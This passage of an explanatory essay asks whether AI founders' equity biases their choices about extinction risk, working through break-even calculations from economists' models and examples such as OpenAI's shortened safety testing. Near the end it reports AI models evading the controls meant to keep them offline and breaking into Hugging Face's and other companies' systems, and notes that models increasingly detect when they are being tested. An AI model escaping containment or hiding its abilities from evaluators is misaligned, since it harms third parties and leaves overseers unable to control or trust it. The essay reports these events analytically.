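# Whether Personal Wealth Can Bias Choices About Risks That Would Ruin Its Holder

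## The argument that executives would die too

The shared-downside argument is the claim that wealth cannot much bias choices about human extinction, because the person making the choice would die with everyone else. It comes up mostly in disputes over the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Founders of some of these companies own stakes worth tens of billions of dollars, and several company heads have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Critics doubt that people with so much money at stake can judge how fast AI can safely be developed. The usual reply is that wealthy people could not use their money if they were dead, so they have at least as much reason as anyone else to be careful about extinction.

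### Extinction, equity and conflicts of interest

An extinction-level risk is a chance of an outcome that kills all or nearly all people, including the decision-maker. With AI, the worry is mainly about losing control of it. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that machines could surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world. Unless their makers succeed in giving them goals that fit human welfare, he writes, such machines may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. A harm short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, leaves most people alive and usually leaves the decision-maker's fortune intact. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but the shared-downside argument requires only a decision-maker who thinks the chance is real and would rather live.

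Equity is an ownership share in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. Investors in a private round in May and June 2026 paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which made each holding worth about $14 billion, by the figures in Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time (an initial public offering, or IPO) at $83 each, which raised each holding to about $20 billion, according to CBS News's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders* puts each holding at about $24 billion a day later. That $4 billion increase came from buyers expecting the company to earn more in the future, and did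 not require the founders to build anything new.

An AI company that falls behind its rivals' systems loses customers to them, so an executive who slows down puts a personal fortune at some risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's IPO filing as telling investors that the company would lose to competitors unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own more capable successors. The company acknowledged in the same filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

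Some people's fortunes depend less on progress than others' do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no direct equity in the company, and most of his money comes from investments elsewhere. NDTV Profit reported in *$30 Billion Mistake* that he now says he should have taken a stake when his co-founder Greg Brockman urged him to. Brockman's own stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder with $24 billion who fulfilled the pledge would still have $4.8 billion, and might care a good deal about how much there was to give.

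A conflict of interest is a private interest that could sway someone's judgement in a duty owed to others, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has one even if her verdict is fair, which is why courts expect her to step aside without proof that she is corrupt. Someone who makes the shared-downside argument can accept this and agree that AI executives may well have a conflict of interest over privacy, prices or the treatment of their workers. They claim only that the executives' private interest and public duty both favour avoiding extinction, so money would not bias the executives' judgement about that risk.

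### The case in its strongest form

In an ordinary conflict of interest, the person deciding can avoid the harm that others suffer. A factory owner can live upstream of the factory, and a trader can sell before the crash. Nobody could escape extinction, and it would leave no heirs to provide for. Wealth also seems to add a reason for care. Shares have value only if customers and stock markets still exist, so a founder with $20 billion in shares has $20 billion more to lose than a clerk who owns none.

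One participant in an online debate about AI companies made this argument with a story about a king. Tired of watching his people die of disease, the king decides to give everyone a new vaccine, though a council of eminent thinkers warns that it will kill them. The king takes the vaccine too, so he will die with his subjects if the council is right. The participant was answering a critic who wanted the heads of AI companies to defend themselves in public debate against their strongest opponents. He thought the shared risk was a much better safeguard, because a chief executive could lose a debate and go straight back to work, whereas a fatal mistake about AI would also kill him and his family.

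The critic replied that the answer depends on the kind of vaccine. One that killed every patient within a week would never spread, but one that injured a tenth of them, or killed them ten years later, might spread quite easily if the king also had a lucrative deal with the neighbouring country that supplied it. The critic thought that high stakes tend to increase the pressure to rationalise. The king's defender found this hard to believe. He thought a ruler might persuade himself that such a vaccine was good for him, but hardly that it was good in general. He did concede that the prospect of glory could, in principle, lead people to rationalise. The argument therefore claims only that wealth has little influence here, and nobody in the exchange said it had none.

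In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, Samin accused Anthropic of resisting regulation and misleading governments about the danger. A commenter who believed in the company's good intentions asked why its leaders would want to "make an extra dollar if misaligned AI kills them" along with everyone else (misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend). The commenter added that in a future where people survive, those who turn out to have done their best for humanity will have far higher status than those who grabbed what they could. If that is right, the wish for status also gives executives a reason to be careful, and critics who name status as the real motive face as much difficulty as those who name money.

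The plainest statement from a shareholder came in September 2026, when Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote on X that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. The Wall Street Journal reported it in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. There is no reason to think Thomas insincere, but nobody is offering him that trade, and he does not run the company. The people who do run it face choices such as whether to delay a launch by two months, where the harm to the share price is fairly clear and the gain in safety is a guess.

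*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI much more capable than people would kill us all. Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to ask why anyone would build such AI if the builders would die too, and they take up the question in an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*. The king's defender appealed to this shared downside to show that executives will be careful. A reader might go further and treat the fact that executives are pressing ahead as evidence that the danger must be small. That inference assumes that the prospect of dying would make executives careful. If wealth or rivalry can lead people into fatal risks, their willingness to proceed is much weaker evidence of how large the risks are.

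Yudkowsky and Soares mention a cynical answer to the puzzle, that the builders expect someone else to do it anyway and might as well get rich before they die. They see a little truth in this but think it exaggerates the psychology. They give more weight to a professional culture that has grown used to extreme risk, to ordinary optimism about one's own projects, and to people's ability to recite the danger without quite believing it.

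Nobody profits from shares after extinction, so the argument rules out the crudest picture of the greedy executive, who is certain that a project will kill everyone and goes ahead for the money. But a cynical founder could still sell shares and enjoy the proceeds in the years that remain. The argument also does not cover the usual case, in which going ahead brings a guaranteed large gain with some chance of death.

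### Four premises

To get from "they would die too" to "their wealth hardly matters", the argument needs four premises:

1. Ruin outweighs any gain in wealth.
2. The decisions that matter are decisions about extinction.
3. The person deciding judges the probability of extinction without bias.
4. Holding back would lower the risk.

If all four premises are true, even a purely selfish executive would hold back whenever going ahead raised the chance of extinction, whatever the shares were worth. The conclusion depends on all four, and each of the main replies is an argument against one of them.

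The claim that ruin outweighs any gain mostly holds when death is certain, but it is much less secure when the chance of death is small. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, but the driver makes the offer even though he would die too. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, has an example with the same 1% risk and more to gain. Someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet and trying to call the project off, which would badly damage their career. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity, and they value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career. A 1% chance of losing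 that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, so they deploy the model. Grace claims only that such values are common enough to make a shared danger a weak deterrent, not that they are admirable.

A critic can also deny that the decisions that matter are about extinction. Executives spend most of their time on launch dates, safety budgets and lobbying. These decisions usually risk lesser harms, which other people may suffer while the executive's shares keep their value. The risk of extinction can also build up through a series of decisions, none of which looks final. Häggström uses the example of tolerating a 2% risk of extinction with each new model. A chief executive who accepts that risk for one release will presumably accept it for the next, and competitors will do the same. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity is still alive falls just below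 one half, although no one ever decided to take a risk that large.

Executives' judgement may still be biased, because they have to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone from contested arguments and incomplete tests. This leaves room for motivated reasoning, which is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. A person who would never knowingly risk their life for money may come to believe that they are not doing so. The heads of the leading companies are unlikely to be ignorant of the danger, since Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis all signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023. But someone can know that a danger exists and still estimate its probability as several times lower than it is.

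The remaining assumption is that holding back would lower the risk. A participant in Samin's thread imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds the decisive system and at 30% if another company does. To that employee, stepping aside looks more dangerous than building it. Another participant objected that the comparison works only if Anthropic's success would stop the others from building theirs. This is a serious objection, because if both systems were built and their dangers were independent, the combined risk would be about 40%, higher than the 30% risk of leaving the field to the rival. Even so, the example describes someone who goes ahead without wanting to die or caring about money.

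Häggström also asks why the leaders keep taking a risk they plainly know about, and he suggests four reasons. They think someone else will do it if they don't; they think humanity is better off if their own company gets there first; their companies have a macho confidence that they can handle it; and they face short-term company and market incentives. Only the last reason is about money, and he does not single out anyone's personal fortune. This is a real difficulty for critics of executive wealth, because rivalry, overconfidence and the needs of the business could produce much the same conduct in a chief executive who owned no shares. Reckless behaviour therefore does not show that owning shares caused it.

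### What "bias" can mean

This argument is hard to settle partly because people on both sides use "bias" to mean different things. Suppose an executive with no shares puts the chance that a new system ends in extinction at 1%, and delays the launch for that reason. She then receives $20 billion in equity and launches the system. Her willingness to accept risk may have changed, so that she still puts the chance at 1% but will now accept it because she has so much to gain. Or her belief about the risk may have changed, so that she is as willing to accept risk as before but now puts the chance at 0.1%. It is also possible that neither has changed and she is responding to rivalry, because a competitor is about to launch, her shares will lose much of their value if it launches first, and her own delay would make the world little safer.

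Willingness to accept risk, beliefs about the danger, and rivalry look alike from outside, since each ends in a launch. The argument that executives would die too applies most directly to willingness to accept risk, because people generally don't want to die and a fortune they can't spend is a poor inducement. It applies much less to beliefs, because the fear of death restrains people only from dangers they think are there. It applies least to rivalry, which the vaccine story leaves out, since the king has no neighbour about to inject his subjects first.

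Thomas's post has the same limits as evidence. It describes what he would give up for a better chance of survival, which concerns his willingness to accept risk. An executive whose estimate of the risk had drifted down to one in a thousand could sincerely write the same sentence and still approve the launch.

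## How much risk of death extra wealth can make worth taking

The shared-downside argument starts from the premise that ruin outweighs any gain in wealth. This seems obvious in Häggström's taxi example, where the driver risks everyone in the car to save five minutes. But people often accept small chances of death for ordinary rewards, as when they drive to work or take a better-paid job on a fishing boat. A company founder who could gain billions of dollars might accept a larger chance of death, even if she cared only about her own life and comfort. The risk she would accept depends on how much the extra money is worth to her, and economists have a standard way to calculate it.

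### The break-even formula

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A person who follows expected utility theory chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a founder can hold back, in which case she certainly lives and has wealth W₀. If she goes ahead she will be richer, with wealth W₁, but she has a probability p of dying along with everyone else. Let being dead have a utility of zero. (Utility has no natural starting point, so this is like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. What matters is how far above it life stands.) Holding back is then worth u(W₀). Going ahead is worth (1 − p) × u(W₁), because the outcome in which she dies adds nothing. The two are equal when the probability of death is

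p* = 1 − u(W₀) / u(W₁)

A person's break-even risk is the highest probability of death at which pursuing extra wealth is still worth it to her. Her break-even risk is 50% if the money would make her life twice as good, and about 1% if it would make her life 1% better.

Taken literally, the premise that ruin outweighs any gain implies a break-even risk of zero, which is true only for someone to whom more money is worth nothing. But the argument would still work if the break-even risk were well below the risks that AI companies run. The formula also assumes that the founder knows the true probability of dying, and mistaken beliefs about it are a separate problem.

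### What a year of life is worth

To get a number from the formula, we need to know how good an ordinary life is compared with how much better more money makes it. Economists take this from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what they would accept to be killed. If 10,000 people each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they spend $14.2 million and save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure. The department updates the guidance each year and uses it to judge whether safety rules and investments are worth their cost.

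In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2023) valued the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States was about $40,000 a person, so a year of life was worth roughly six years of consumption. More recent figures give nearly the same ratio. The U.S. Department of Transportation's value for 2023 is $13.2 million, or $330,000 a year over 40 years. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts consumption per person in 2023 at about $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 5.9 years of consumption.

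The ratio can be converted into utility. A person who accepts a tiny extra risk of death loses that fraction of u(c), the value of their life at consumption c. Each extra dollar gives them u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The price they put on risk is therefore u(c) divided by u′(c). If we set average consumption and the marginal utility at that level both to 1, a ratio of six means that life at that level is worth 6 units of utility.

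### How fast the value of money falls

An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. How much risk of death extra wealth can justify depends on how quickly that benefit shrinks as a person gets richer. Economists often describe this with constant relative risk aversion, a family of curves on which people are equally willing to gamble a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. A single number, γ (gamma), sets how sharply each curve bends.

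When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic. Every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 units, and there is no upper limit. When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it. On Jones's scale the ceiling is 7 units, so an average American, at 6, already has six-sevenths of the maximum that consumption could provide.

Jones built a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In its simplest form, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at six, so society weighs 10% growth against a loss of 6% and goes ahead. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop once a year of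 life is worth ten years of consumption.

With logarithmic utility, society runs the AI for 40 years before stopping, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction has reached about one in three. With γ at 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the danger is 2% a year, society should not start in either case, because 2% times six is more than the 10% growth rate. Jones describes the annual risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing what the answer depends on.

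In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single one at the outset and calculates the largest risk worth taking to raise growth from the usual 2% to 10%. This cutoff is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. If the reward is instead immediate infinite consumption, the almost logarithmic cutoff rises to 93%, but the cutoff when γ is 2 rises only to about 7%, because even infinite consumption cannot raise utility above its ceiling. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result for a planner acting on humanity's behalf. Their planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction and might give up the technology altogether, unless utility has no upper limit.

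These models are about societies, but the first applies equally well to one self-interested person. Everybody in it faces the same danger and enjoys the same growth, so the size of the population cancels out. To apply it to an executive, we have to replace the gain everyone shares with the gain the executive would receive.

### A tenfold gain for the average person and for a billionaire

The following figures use Jones's scale but are not in his paper. Each is the break-even risk for someone whose consumption would rise tenfold if the gamble succeeded.

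| Consumption before the gain | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference level (about $40,000 a year) | 28% | 13% |
| 10 times the reference | 22% | 1.3% |
| 100 times the reference | 18% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 times the reference | 15% | 0.013% |

In the top row, life is worth 6 units before the gain. On the logarithmic curve, a tenfold rise adds 2.3 units, so the break-even risk of death is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. With γ at 2, the same rise takes life from 6 units to 6.9, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. The bottom row describes someone who consumes $40 million a year, roughly what a fortune of $1 billion yields at 4%. On the logarithmic curve, the value of that person's life rises from 12.9 units to 15.2, which still justifies a 15% risk of death, slightly less than the risk in Russian roulette. With γ at 2, it rises from 6.999 units to 6.9999, and the break-even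 risk is about 1 in 7,800.

Whether ruin outweighs a gain in wealth depends on how fast the value of money falls. If it falls quickly, the premise is close to true for billionaires but not for people of average means. If it falls slowly, the premise is false for both. Small differences in γ matter a good deal. At 1.5, halfway between the two curves, the break-even risk is 19% for the average person and 0.5% for the billionaire.

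We can judge the curves by how careful each implies a billionaire would be in daily life. With γ at 2, the billionaire would pay about $11 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, while an average American on Jones's scale would pay $10. Someone willing to pay $11 million to avoid such a small risk would hardly ski, sail or travel by helicopter. The logarithmic curve gives about $21,000, which seems closer to how rich people live. This is weak evidence against the γ = 2 result, the most comforting in the table, because Jones fitted his scale to an average American, and stretching it a thousandfold is guesswork.

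### What equity adds

If AI goes well, it could make nearly everyone richer, so a person with no shares might accept some risk, as an executive might. The difference is that the executive also holds equity.

Suppose that successful AI would double everyone's consumption, and that two people both consume at the reference level now and would die in the same catastrophe. They differ only in that one of them owns shares that would multiply her consumption by a further ten, to 20 times the reference. On the logarithmic curve, the break-even risk is 10% for the person without shares and 33% for the shareholder. With γ at 2, the figures are 8% and 14%.

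This helps assess the argument that a founder with $20 billion in shares has more to lose than a clerk. Jones agrees that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. But the effect of the founder's shares depends on what they would be worth if she held back. If they would keep their value, they make the life she is risking more comfortable. If they would become worthless, they are part of what she would gain by going ahead. Much of an AI founder's equity is probably part of that gain, since its value depends on keeping up with rivals.

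Suppose a founder has $20 billion and would be left with $2 billion if her company stopped. With the same 4% yield, her break-even risk is about 14% on the logarithmic curve and about 1 in 16,000 with γ at 2. Most decisions put less money at stake. For a gain like the $4 billion that each Anthropic co-founder made in about a day after the IPO, the break-even risk is about 1.1% on the logarithmic curve and 1 in 840,000 with γ at 2. A purely selfish founder with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a 1% chance of extinction for a one-day stock gain of that size, though such a chance is very large by any public standard.

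On both curves, gaining a fortune justifies a greater risk of death for someone who is not already rich. For example, an engineer on an average income whose shares would multiply her consumption by ten has a higher break-even risk than a founder whose billions would also grow tenfold. If equity affects anyone's willingness to accept risk, the effect should be clearest among employees and founders who are not yet rich.

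Both curves, however, describe money that people spend on themselves, and few people could spend $20 billion that way. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and a donor who expects the tenth billion to do nearly as much good as the first has much less reason to lose interest in more money as the total grows. The same may be true of someone who wants money for influence or to beat a rival. A donor who cares that much about strangers should also care about the risk of killing them, but a founder who mainly wants influence might not.

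### Gains enjoyed before ruin

The cases so far assume that death comes at once, before anybody can spend anything, but it could come later. AI Impacts notes that in a large class of scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, so the risk does not cancel the benefits people enjoy in the meantime. Growiec and Prettner include similar cases, such as an AI that takes control peacefully and becomes deadly only after it gains some new capability.

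A delay before the catastrophe raises the acceptable risk. Suppose the founder has 40 years left, the money arrives immediately, and any catastrophe would come after N years. If she holds back, she gets 40 ordinary years. If she goes ahead, she gets N rich years for certain, and the other 40 − N only if things turn out well. If she cares equally about every year, her break-even risk is the break-even risk for an immediate catastrophe multiplied by 40/(40 − N). A ten-year delay therefore raises it by a third, and a 20-year delay doubles it. For an average person offered a tenfold gain, a 20-year delay raises the break-even risk from 28% to 55% on the logarithmic curve, and from 13% to 26% with γ at 2.

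If the delay is long enough, even certain death can be worth accepting. On the logarithmic curve, that average person would choose 29 rich years followed by death over 40 ordinary ones. Impatience strengthens the effect of delay. For someone who discounts each future year by 3%, a ten-year delay before the catastrophe multiplies the break-even risk by about 1.6. For the billionaire with γ at 2, though, even doubling the break-even risk of 0.013% would raise it to only 0.026%.

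Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model a selfish person who may die in any year, either alone or along with everyone else. The person's discount rate is the sum of the two risks, because a selfish person has no reason to care which of them strikes. If they come to believe that extinction is more likely, they care less about the future and spend sooner. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to invest in preventing it.

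Jones, in his later paper, finds a much stronger selfish case for prevention. With a value of life of $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's income per person. In his central case, society should spend nearly 16% of its income each year for a decade on making AI safer, even if no one cares about future generations. The two results differ mostly because people in Jones's model can pay to lower the risk, and they gain more from doing so when the risk is larger. In the *Paradox of Doom* model, the risk stays constant, so knowing about it only makes saving for the future seem less worthwhile.

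Jones finds that selfish people who want to live would spend a great deal on safety, which is good evidence for part of the shared-downside argument. But in his model everyone shares both the cost and the benefit. An executive who delays a product bears much of the cost alone, while everyone on Earth gets the extra safety.

### One death among billions

An externality is a cost of a choice that falls on people other than the one who makes it, such as the harm a factory does to people downstream when it pollutes their river. Someone who risks causing extinction would bear part of the cost himself, like a factory owner who drinks from the same river, but most of it would still fall on other people.

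A safety measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth about $21,000 to the billionaire personally on the logarithmic curve, or $11 million with γ at 2. It would be worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans, at $10 each. A purely selfish billionaire would refuse to pay $50 million for it on either curve, although it would be worth 68 times that to the country. Even the very high value of the billionaire's survival on the steeper curve accounts for the loss of only one life.

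The same reasoning applies to people who do care about humanity, such as the developer in Katja Grace's example for AI Impacts, who accepts a 1% chance that the next model is the dangerous one. If calling off the project would end the developer's career, they would have to value humanity's future 100 times as highly as that career for a 1% chance of losing that future to justify stopping. Many decent people may not value it that highly in practice, whatever they would say if asked.

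Her other example is about someone without power who needs legal help and can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. They think AI systems like this one are gradually taking control of resources away from people, and they object to this. But one more customer adds very little to the problem, and saving $9,900 matters a lot to them, so they hire the AI. Executives may feel much the same about a single release, particularly if they think a rival would otherwise make it.

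The externality also includes benefits. An executive who holds back denies other people cures and cheaper goods, and a selfish executive would ignore those losses too. In Jones's first model, the good and bad effects on others grow together with the population, so the selfish choice and the public-spirited one are the same. The two choices differ when the person deciding receives much more of the benefit than everyone else but faces the same chance of death, as an executive with a large equity stake does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

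The people who share the risk have usually had no say in it. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that Dario Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström will live to be 65. Amodei faces the danger too, but that does not give Häggström a choice or compensate him for sharing the risk.

### A longer life as a private gain

Advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing as well as make an executive richer. For someone who already has billions, the health benefits could be far more tempting than more money.

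In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the standpoint of everyone now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He thinks the common comparison with Russian roulette is misleading. The average person has about 40 years left, but could expect about 1,400 if medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A gamble on 1,400 years gives a longer expected life than a certain 40 if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3%, so people who wanted to live as long as possible should accept any risk of extinction below about 97%.

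That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put the break-even risk at 33%. If people discounted future years at 3%, a rate Bostrom uses in his fuller models, the break-even risk for 1,400 years would fall to about 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it, which suggests that extra centuries are worth less to most of us than the first few decades.

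Jones finds the same thing in his own model. When AI also halves the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3. The ceiling on the value of extra money doesn't apply to extra years of life, because they are measured in the same units as the thing being risked. So a founder who would accept almost no risk of death for another billion might still accept a large one in the hope of living for centuries.

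This does not show that wealth causes bias, because a founder with no shares would want to live just as long. An executive who pressed ahead in order to live longer would share that motive with most people. If anything, Bostrom's analysis suggests that rich and healthy people should be more patient than others, because those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He leaves out the "disproportionate profits and glory" that might go to the people who launch a successful system, which are the gains that set executives apart from everyone else.

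The wish for a long life also doesn't justify skipping a short delay. Bostrom often finds that, once systems powerful enough to be dangerous exist, the best plan for people alive today is to pause for months or a few years while safety work on the real system makes quick progress. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 0.4% chance of dying of ordinary causes during a two-month launch delay, so the delay is worth it to them if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. For a healthy middle-aged executive, an even smaller reduction would be enough. A desire to live longer would therefore be a poor explanation for such a person's refusal to wait.

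### Objections to treating one's own death as a price

People put a price on small risks to their own lives whenever they choose a cheaper car or a more dangerous job. The objection that no sane person would do this is much stronger for large risks, because the value of a statistical life is estimated only from small ones. The two curves agree closely for small risks, and both imply that an average person would want about 6% more consumption for life to accept a 1% chance of death. For an even chance of death, the logarithmic curve implies that the person would want 400 times their present consumption, and with γ at 2 no sum is enough for any risk above one in seven. We have no good way to check these figures, because hardly anyone faces such offers.

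Extinction also involves more than one's own death. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Someone replied that this was true, but that people also want their parents to live, which favours launching superintelligence sooner. Growiec and Prettner show that having children makes extinction different from an individual death, because a dying parent can take comfort in the children who survive, whereas extinction leaves no one. Jones raises a related doubt about his own model, which treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that losing everyone is worse, and he accepts that this could justify more caution.

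The formula can easily include concern for others by giving extinction a negative value instead of zero, set by how much the executive minds the loss of everyone else. If she minds it as much as losing her own life at the reference level, the break-even risk for a tenfold gain falls from 28% to 16% on the logarithmic curve, and from 13% to 7% with γ at 2. The logarithmic figure falls to 1% only if she minds the loss of others about 37 times as much as her own death.

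Drake Thomas, who wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, may well be someone like this. If his shares would multiply an average income by ten, a purely selfish person would not make that trade under either curve. Either the extra wealth means very little to him or, more probably, he is counting other people's lives as well as his own.

A person who values each stranger at only about one two-hundred-millionth of themselves would mind the deaths of 8 billion others 37 times as much as their own, so the standard is not demanding. But people's concern for others does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected, and AI Impacts observes that many claim not to care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake. An executive who does care about other people would have a strong reason to hold back, but the shared-downside argument relies on the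 executive's fear of dying with them, which is a much weaker restraint.

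## Harms short of extinction that fall on other people

The shared-downside argument is also limited because it treats only decisions about extinction as important. Most of an executive's decisions, such as those about release dates, testing, safety staffing and lobbying, risk lesser harms that fall mainly on other people, and the fear of dying gives the executive little reason to get those decisions right.

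### What a two-month delay costs

Suppose a founder owns a fifth of a company worth $100 billion, so that her shares are worth $20 billion. The company's testers ask for two more months with a new model before it goes on sale. A rival is about to release something similar, and the founder expects that waiting would cut the share price by 1%. That would cost the shareholders $1 billion between them, and $200 million of it would be hers. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

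The testers worry that criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals and businesses. They think two more months would lower the chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%. An attack would do $100 billion of damage, so waiting would save the potential victims $2 billion on average, twice what it would cost the shareholders. But the founder is not one of the victims, and if the company didn't have to compensate anyone, she would expect the scandal to take 20% off the share price, or $4 billion off her own fortune. An extra 2% chance of losing $4 billion costs her $80 million on average. Launching now saves her $200 million, so she would launch if she cared only about money.

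The chance of her own death hardly affects the calculation. Suppose the attack would kill 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and she is as likely as anyone else to be among them. Launching early then raises her chance of dying by one in 400 million. By the break-even formula, a gain of about $800 would offset that with logarithmic utility, and about $7 million with γ at 2, both small compared with $200 million.

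Equity can therefore bias this decision even if the founder would never knowingly risk her life for money. A chief executive on a fixed salary would not lose $200 million by waiting, although he might worry about his job. But if the founder expected the delay to lower the share price by less than 0.4%, her fear of scandal would be enough to make her wait.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

OpenAI gave its testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a newer and more capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work. They said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. One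 tester called the change "reckless", a remark also quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test lasting a few days could easily miss such capabilities, unless testing methods had improved a great deal since then. OpenAI said its methods had improved because it had automated much of the testing. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

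The report also raised doubts about which models OpenAI had tested. Testers may need to train a model further on specialist data to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, which is slow and expensive. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this training only with older, less capable models, and that it sometimes tested checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released.

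This is fairly good evidence that competition can shorten safety testing, but much weaker evidence about personal wealth. Altman ran OpenAI without any direct equity in it, so a fortune in its shares can't explain his part in the decision, though his co-founder Brockman did have a large stake. The report did not show that o3 was dangerous. It does show that people inside a company argue about days of testing and the quality of checkpoints even when the danger is a weapon that could kill millions.

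Testing has since become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If a week of testing now reveals less, companies need more time to learn the same amount, but most of the rules they follow on managing risk are still voluntary.

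### The attack on Hugging Face

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

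The intruders reached some internal datasets and several login credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with its public models. OpenAI later said its models had breached several other services. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, describes the known data loss as fairly benign because it consisted of answers to a hacking test.

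Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its models, but its staff had to find the intruders, work out what they had taken and call in the FBI. The models also damaged OpenAI's systems and reputation, and the company later paused some of its training. But nobody's life was in danger, so an executive who cared only about survival would have had little reason to prevent this attack.

There is no evidence that haste or anyone's fortune caused the OpenAI incident. Longer testing would not have helped, because the tests themselves did the damage. The incident is better evidence of who is harmed when an AI company makes a mistake. Other AI companies have made mistakes too. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies and that a Meta model had breached another during a security test.

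### Disasters that money can soften

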